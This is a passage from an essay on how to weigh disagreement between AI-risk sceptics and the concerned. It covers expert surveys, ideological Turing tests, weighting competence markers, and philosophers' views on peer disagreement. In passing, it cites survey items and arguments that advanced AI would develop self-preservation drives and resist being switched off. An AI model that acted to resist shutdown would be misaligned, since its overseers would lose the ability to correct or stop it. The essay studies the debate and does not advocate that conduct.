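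People who knew the safety terms were slightly less likely to agree with sceptical statements. The strongest correlation was −0.30, between familiarity with "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that we can always just turn AI systems off if they behave badly. For the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, it was −0.23. A correlation of −0.30 means familiarity accounts for 9% of the variation in the answers, and in a sample this small the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.5. Familiarity with the term had almost no relation (0.09) to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

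The survey's abstract is wrong to say that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% is the share who said they knew the idea well or fairly well. In another table, 63% had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it, and more than 37% had heard of it.

Respondents also rated themselves, and nobody checked whether they could explain the terms. A person may also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence.

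Sceptics can also use the same data against the concerned. There were only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single Cambridge fellowship, and they were less familiar than other respondents with some machine learning concepts, including Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model. Across the whole sample, people who knew more about Markov random fields were more likely to agree that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about (correlation 0.28). Each camp can therefore accuse the other of not knowing the relevant material, on evidence of about the same strength.

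Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, reading about AI risk should change sceptics' minds. Field had respondents read either one of three short warnings about technology or a short news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their views shifted little, and the data were too weak to show that the warnings had any effect. A few minutes of reading is a poor test, but eight weeks of study and argument also barely moved the sceptics in the 2023 project.

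### What a pass is worth

People can pass an ideological Turing test for reasons unrelated to good judgment. A reader of Caplan's post suggested that minorities have an advantage because the majority's views surround them. The reader, an American Jew, expected to pass for a Christian far more easily than any Christian friend could pass for a Jew. Caplan's own bet relied on a similar asymmetry. He said libertarian economists learn Krugman's worldview as part of their degree, whereas Krugman would have to learn theirs in his spare time.

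Brand and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it. Vegans and people who refused the vaccine are both minorities, but neither group did better than the majority relative to the baseline. Writers who said they often read about the subject or discussed it with opponents did no better either. This mildly eases the worry about exposure, but it is also evidence against the idea that the test rewards people for studying the other side.

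Language models are a more serious problem for the marker's validity. Experimental History notes that its writers took part before ChatGPT, when it was harder to produce convincing text on demand. A current model can write a fluent essay for either camp, but that doesn't prove that its estimate of the chance of catastrophe is sound. The organisers of a new test would also have to supervise the writers, since anyone could ask a model to write the fake essay.

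Stating an argument is also a different skill from weighing it. Suppose an argument has five steps that must all be true. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, given the steps before it, will put the conclusion at 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. Someone who gives each step 30% will put it at 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%. Both could state the five steps accurately enough to pass the test, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 200.

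Caplan thought the test could also be evidence about the views themselves. He argued that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. In the 2023 project, both groups could explain most of the other's position and continued to reject it, which by Caplan's rule counts against both positions.

The best case for the marker is that people who can't state the other side's view haven't assessed it. Caplan quotes John Stuart Mill: "He who knows only his own side of the case knows little of that." Someone who can't state the argument that AI systems would resist being switched off hasn't assessed it, so their low estimate of AI risk can't reflect a judgment of that argument. Likewise, someone who thinks all sceptics expect AI progress to stop hasn't assessed the view of sceptics who expect powerful AI but doubt that it would kill everyone.

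For that reason, a fail may be much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose 90% of good judges of AI risk would pass, and 70% of poor judges would too. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and would raise confidence that someone is a good judge from 50% to 56%. A fail would have a ratio of 0.1/0.3, and would lower it from 50% to 25%. The pattern will hold for any test that most people pass.

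A commenter under Caplan's post argued that even failing the test means little. If someone offers a proof that one equals five, the commenter wrote, nobody needs to find the line where they divided by zero, because the conclusion is plainly false. A sceptic who dismissed the case for AI risk this way would break Independence, because the two sides disagree about whether its conclusion is false.

A sceptic can make a more careful version of this reply without breaking Independence. A concerned participant in the 2023 project, summarising the sceptics, wrote that long chains of reasoning with vague concepts and no direct evidence are often wrong. Anyone could hold that view before hearing of AI risk, and it would justify some doubt about the argument even if they hadn't studied each step. But it applies only if the argument is of that kind, and a sceptic has to know the argument fairly well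 to tell.

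## If the markers are combined, is one side more reliable or are they peers?

Each of the four markers is weak evidence by itself. Combining them into a single score might provide stronger evidence, but simply adding them up can count the same ability twice. People who are good at predicting what other forecasters will say also seem to be good at short-range forecasting, so those two scores partly measure the same skill.

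The essay website Read the Sequences gives an example in which one piece of evidence alone would make a claim 90% likely and another alone would make it 9% likely. Those two numbers are not enough to calculate how likely the claim is given both, because the answer also depends on how the two pieces of evidence are related.

### Weights for overlapping markers

Suppose the best prediction of someone's competence from two markers is:

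expected competence = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂

All the quantities are in standard deviations from the average, and c is the correlation between the two scores within a camp. People who score one standard deviation higher on the first marker will, on average, score c higher on the second. Their expected competence is therefore higher by w₁ + c × w₂, which has to equal the first marker's validity, r₁. By the same reasoning, r₂ = w₂ + c × w₁. Solving the two equations gives:

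w₁ = (r₁ − c × r₂) / (1 − c²)

The formula for w₂ is the same with r₁ and r₂ swapped. If the markers are unrelated, c is zero and each weight equals the marker's validity.

Suppose both validities are 0.3 and c is 0.5. Each weight is then (0.3 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.2. If the concerned are 0.2 standard deviations ahead on the first marker and 0.3 behind on the second, the expected difference in competence is:

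0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.02

The sceptics come out slightly ahead. A random sceptic would be a better judge than a random concerned person about 50.6% of the time.

Double counting causes a larger error when both markers favour the same camp. If the concerned led by 0.3 on each marker, someone who multiplied each gap by 0.3 and added the results would expect a difference of 0.18, when the correct figure is 0.12.

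The overlap also limits how much adding markers can help. Two markers like these have a combined validity of about 0.35, only slightly better than 0.3 for one alone. Four would reach about 0.38, and adding more could never raise it above 0.42, because each new marker mostly repeats information the others already provide.

A marker can lose all its weight when combined with another. Suppose publications have a validity of 0.05, forecasting records have a validity of 0.3, and the two have a correlation of 0.2. The weight on publications is then about −0.01, so anyone who already had the forecasting records could ignore the publications.

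Nobody seems to have measured these correlations for the AI dispute, which would require scoring the same people on several markers. The XPT comes closest, since its participants answered questions about events and about each other's forecasts.

### Choosing the markers after seeing the scores

In the worked example, which side leads depends on which marker is dropped. Without the second marker, the first returns to its full weight of 0.3, and the concerned lead by 0.06. Without the first, the sceptics lead by 0.09. These leads are small, corresponding to 51.7% and 52.5% in the comparison of random members, but either camp could use its lead to claim it had the better judges.

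Readers on either side could easily find a respectable reason to drop the marker that counts against them. A concerned reader could say that machine learning papers have little to do with danger, and a sceptical reader could say the same about predicting benchmark scores. Both objections have some merit, so it is hard to tell whether someone is raising them because of the result. With four unrelated markers, each equally likely to favour either camp, there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one favours a given camp.

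Small changes to the validities can have the same effect. If the first marker's validity were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the weights would become 0.33 and 0.13, and the concerned would lead by about 0.03. To tell a validity of 0.4 from one of 0.3 reliably, researchers would need about 600 people whose judgment of AI risk they could already score, and they have none.

The two camps should therefore agree on the markers and weights before anyone looks at the scores. If they cannot agree on a marker's validity, they can write down both figures and run the calculation with each. If the winner changes, they should call the result a tie. It is too late to do this properly for the XPT's 38 resolved questions, whose results are public, but the camps could still do it for the questions that resolve in 2030.

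### Does a tie make the camps peers?

If the camps had fixed the weights in advance and the result were still −0.02, neither could use the markers to claim better judgment. But together the two markers account for only about 12% of the variation in judgment within a camp (0.35 squared), and the camps could differ in the qualities behind the other 88%.

Under Independence, both camps should set b, the difference in competence between people with equal scores, at zero until someone has evidence about it. This stops either camp from simply assuming it is more competent, but it isn't evidence that b is actually zero. If one camp were half a standard deviation better in ways that neither marker detects, a random member of that camp would be a better judge than a random member of the other about 64% of the time, and the scores could look exactly the same.

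Whether the tie should change anyone's estimate depends on the standard they apply. Christensen compared two, which Vavova named. The stricter, the No Independent Reason Principle, requires people to revise their estimate unless they have independent reason to think themselves better placed than their opponent. Christensen favours the Good Independent Reason Principle, which requires them to revise only as far as they have good independent reason to think the opponent equally reliable.

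These principles lead to different conclusions about the AI dispute. Under No Independent Reason, both camps must revise their views a lot, because a lead of 0.02 gives neither a good reason to think itself more reliable. Under Good Independent Reason, they need to revise them only a little, because a tie on two weak markers is poor evidence that the camps are equally reliable.

Like Christensen, Vavova objects that an opponent who disputed everything could use the stricter rule, No Independent Reason, to make people give up nearly all their beliefs. The objection is weaker in the AI dispute, because the camps agree about a great deal, including how to score a forecast. Someone could apply the rule only to opponents who share that much common ground, but would still have to explain why a lack of evidence about who is better should count as evidence of a mistake.

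Vavova says that, under the weaker principle, conciliationism gives no guidance when independent evidence runs out. It neither requires people to treat their opponents as peers nor permits treating them as inferiors. A sceptic who keeps their estimate at 0.12% therefore can't justify it by saying that the concerned are worse judges, and has to rely on the arguments about AI.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that if there is no fact about how reliable an opponent is, there should be no fact about what to believe either. Vavova replies that conciliationism is only a rule for handling one kind of evidence. She compares it to the rule that people who know the objective chance of an event should match their confidence to it. When people don't know the chance, that rule doesn't apply, and they have to use whatever other evidence they have.

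If the camps tied on competence, knowing which camp Hinton and LeCun each belong to wouldn't help in deciding which is the better judge, but one could still be better than the other. Two people picked at random, one from each of two camps with the same average competence and the same bell-shaped spread, differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average.

### How far should each side move?

Christensen's rule is to concede in proportion to the independent evidence. To apply it, he would have people ask how likely it is that their opponent is sincere, is well informed and has reasoned correctly, and how good their grounds are for each answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the grounds for judging sincerity and knowledge were fairly good, because the participants argued for weeks, the institute published their forecasts under aliases, and each group could state most of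 the other's case. The markers are supposed to measure whether someone has reasoned correctly, but there is little evidence on that question.

Christensen says nobody has a formula for how far to move, so the numbers below are only an illustration. The starting points are the two groups' estimates, 20% and 0.12%, and the midpoint is the geometric mean of the odds, which is 1.7%.

| Distance moved towards the midpoint (in log odds) | Concerned | Sceptics |
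|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.12% |
| One tenth | 16% | 0.16% |
| Half | 6.2% | 0.45% |
| All the way | 1.7% | 1.7% |

If the evidence that the camps are peers is as weak as the markers suggest, the second row seems roughly right, and the camps' estimates would still be a hundredfold apart. Under No Independent Reason, both camps would end up near the bottom row, and the sceptics' estimate would be about ten times higher than in the second row.

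Christensen rejects splitting the difference as a general rule, even between clear peers. Suppose someone is 92% sure of a claim, having already allowed for the chance of a mistake, and learns that a peer has separately arrived at 91%. The peer's answer is evidence that there was no mistake, so the person should become more confident, but averaging would make them slightly less confident.

People also have to count the peers who agree with them. Vavova points out that someone with a hundred peers, 70 of whom share their view, may stay more confident than someone whose peers are evenly split. About three quarters of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 put the chance of disaster at 1% or more, so a sceptic at 0.12% who regards them as peers has more reason to revise their estimate than someone at 20%. If the sceptic counts the XPT's superforecasters, whose median for extinction was 0.38%, it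 is mostly the concerned who have reason to revise theirs. The two groups answered somewhat different questions, but the choice of whom to count as peers probably matters more than any evidence from the markers.

### Are there any real peers?

King (2012), in *Disagreement*, argues that people rarely have good reason to regard an opponent as a peer on a complicated question. On his definition of peer disagreement, the two people must disagree about the same claim, have the same relevant evidence and be equally disposed to respond to it well. They must also have good reason to think they meet these conditions.

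He imagines two philosophers, Peter and David, who try to meet these conditions by reading the same books, attending the same conferences and logging their hours of reading and thinking until the logs match. The participants in the 2023 project made an unusual effort to share their evidence, but the sceptics typically spent far longer on the project than the concerned did, so their logs would not have matched. Even Peter and David might have different intuitions, which some philosophers count as evidence and which one person can't pass on to another. Many disagreements about AI seem to involve intuitions of this kind, such as how far to trust an argument about machines that don't exist.

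King allows that unequal strengths can cancel out. Scott may be better at logic and Tim at reading instruments, yet the two may be equally reliable overall. The worked example has the same structure, with one side ahead on one marker and behind on the other.

Relaxing the definition of "peer" could make peers common, but King warns that a small difference in evidence can matter a great deal. If the detective Holmes has all of his colleague Mason's clues plus the one that proves the defendant guilty, he can reasonably ignore Mason's doubts. Justin defines peers less strictly, as people in an equally good position to be accurate, and thinks real people can meet that standard. This is close to the reliability sense of "peer", which doesn't require the camps to have read the same papers.

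A shortage of peers doesn't justify either camp in keeping its belief, however. King thinks that being unclear about who is better placed can itself undermine a belief. He suggests a principle that people can't rationally keep a disputed belief unless they have a reason to think their own position makes them more likely to be right. He finds this plausible, but leaves open whether the reason has to be independent of the dispute. If it does, the tie leaves both camps without one, and King's principle is about as demanding as No Independent Reason. If it doesn't, both camps easily satisfy the principle, because each already has arguments for thinking the other wrong.

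### May people use their original reasons after all?

Christensen points out that Independence by itself doesn't require anyone to change their mind. It is a rule for assessing an opponent, and people need a further rule for what to do with the assessment. Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, accepts that Independence would plausibly lead to conciliationism, but argues that Independence is false.

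In one of Lord's cases, you have moved into a flat and keep getting letters for Adams, the previous tenant. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, concludes from the letters that Adams lives there. You know that only you and your roommate do. Under Independence, you may dismiss Priscilla's opinion because you have more evidence, but you may not cite that evidence. Lord finds this bizarre, and imagines a referee who stays silent while you say that you have more evidence but blows a whistle when you start to list it.

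A researcher who has seen an AI company's unpublished safety tests could be in your position in Lord's case, and an outsider in Priscilla's. The researcher could then cite those tests when judging the outsider's opinion. The case would help less with the 2023 project, where people who had seen much of the same material still disagreed.

Lord has a more controversial case for that situation. Your roommate, Mark, has all the evidence you have and is normally as reliable as you are, yet he thinks Adams lives in the flat. Lord says you can dismiss Mark's view because your evidence is so strong, without first checking whether he is drunk. To dismiss the other camp this way, someone would need evidence about AI risk as good as your evidence about who lives in your home. Hinton, who is in the concerned camp, calls any probability put on that risk a wild guess.

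Lord thinks supporters of conciliationism should work out when someone's original reasons are strong enough to justify dismissing a peer. He leaves that question for another occasion and doesn't claim to have refuted conciliationism. Justin instead keeps a narrower version of Independence, in which people set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. Either approach might let the camps keep some evidence that the original principle excludes, but neither shows how much their arguments about AI are worth.

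Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores whether anyone reasoned well. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he defends the Total Evidence View, which holds that what a person is justified in believing depends on all their evidence, including both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees.

In Kelly's main example, as Christensen retells it, two peers called Right and Wrong study the same evidence, which supports a 20% chance that a claim is true. Right says 20% and Wrong says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, as if the evidence no longer mattered. Kelly thinks the disagreement gives Right some reason to move, but that Right should stay well below 50%.

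If Kelly is correct, the camp that has assessed the evidence on AI risk better should change its view less. But each camp thinks it is that camp, so if both follow Kelly's advice, both will change their views too little. His view could correctly describe what each side is justified in believing and still not help them find out which side has assessed the evidence better. It doesn't allow either side to ignore the disagreement, though.

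### The undecided onlooker

Christensen agrees with Kelly about how a third party should weigh the opinions of Right and Wrong, but not about how Right should weigh them. A third party who can assess the evidence would get 20%, then notice that one peer agrees and one disagrees. Averaging the three opinions would give 40%. Right can't reason this way, because Right's own opinion is already one of the three and can't confirm itself. If you work out that a bill comes to $43, you should become more confident when a friend also gets $43, but not when you remember your own answer.

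Evidence that a person may have reasoned badly matters especially for that person's own conclusions. Someone who may have taken a drug that impairs his algebra should doubt his answer, but whether he took it doesn't matter to other people working on the same problem.

Committed participants in the AI dispute already have estimates, and weak evidence about their opponents moves them only a little. An undecided onlooker has no estimate yet, so her task is different. If she can follow the arguments, she should form her own view and use it along with the two camps' views, though she will then be close to being a participant herself. If she can't follow them and has found no reason to prefer either camp, she may simply average the two camps' estimates.

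Equal weights would then be a default, and an onlooker shouldn't conclude from them that the camps are equally reliable. Vavova remarks that someone who knows only that two people have radically different worldviews should have no confidence that they are equally likely to be right about anything. But if the onlooker has to vote or choose a career, she can't wait for a better comparison, so she can use equal weights for now and change them readily when she gets new evidence.

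She also has to decide how to average. If she thinks one of the two estimates is correct and gives each an even chance of being the one, the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12% ≈ 10%

If she sees both estimates as rough measurements of the same quantity, each likely to be wrong by some multiple, the geometric mean of the odds makes more sense, and it gives 1.7%. The first method treats the sceptics' figure almost as zero, so it would hardly matter whether they said 0.12% or 0.0001%. The geometric mean lets a single extremely low estimate greatly reduce the answer.

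The choice of method matters far more than the markers do. Suppose the onlooker gives the concerned side 52% of the weight because it has a small lead on the markers. Her answer rises from 10.1% to 10.5% by the first method, and from 1.7% to 1.9% by the second.
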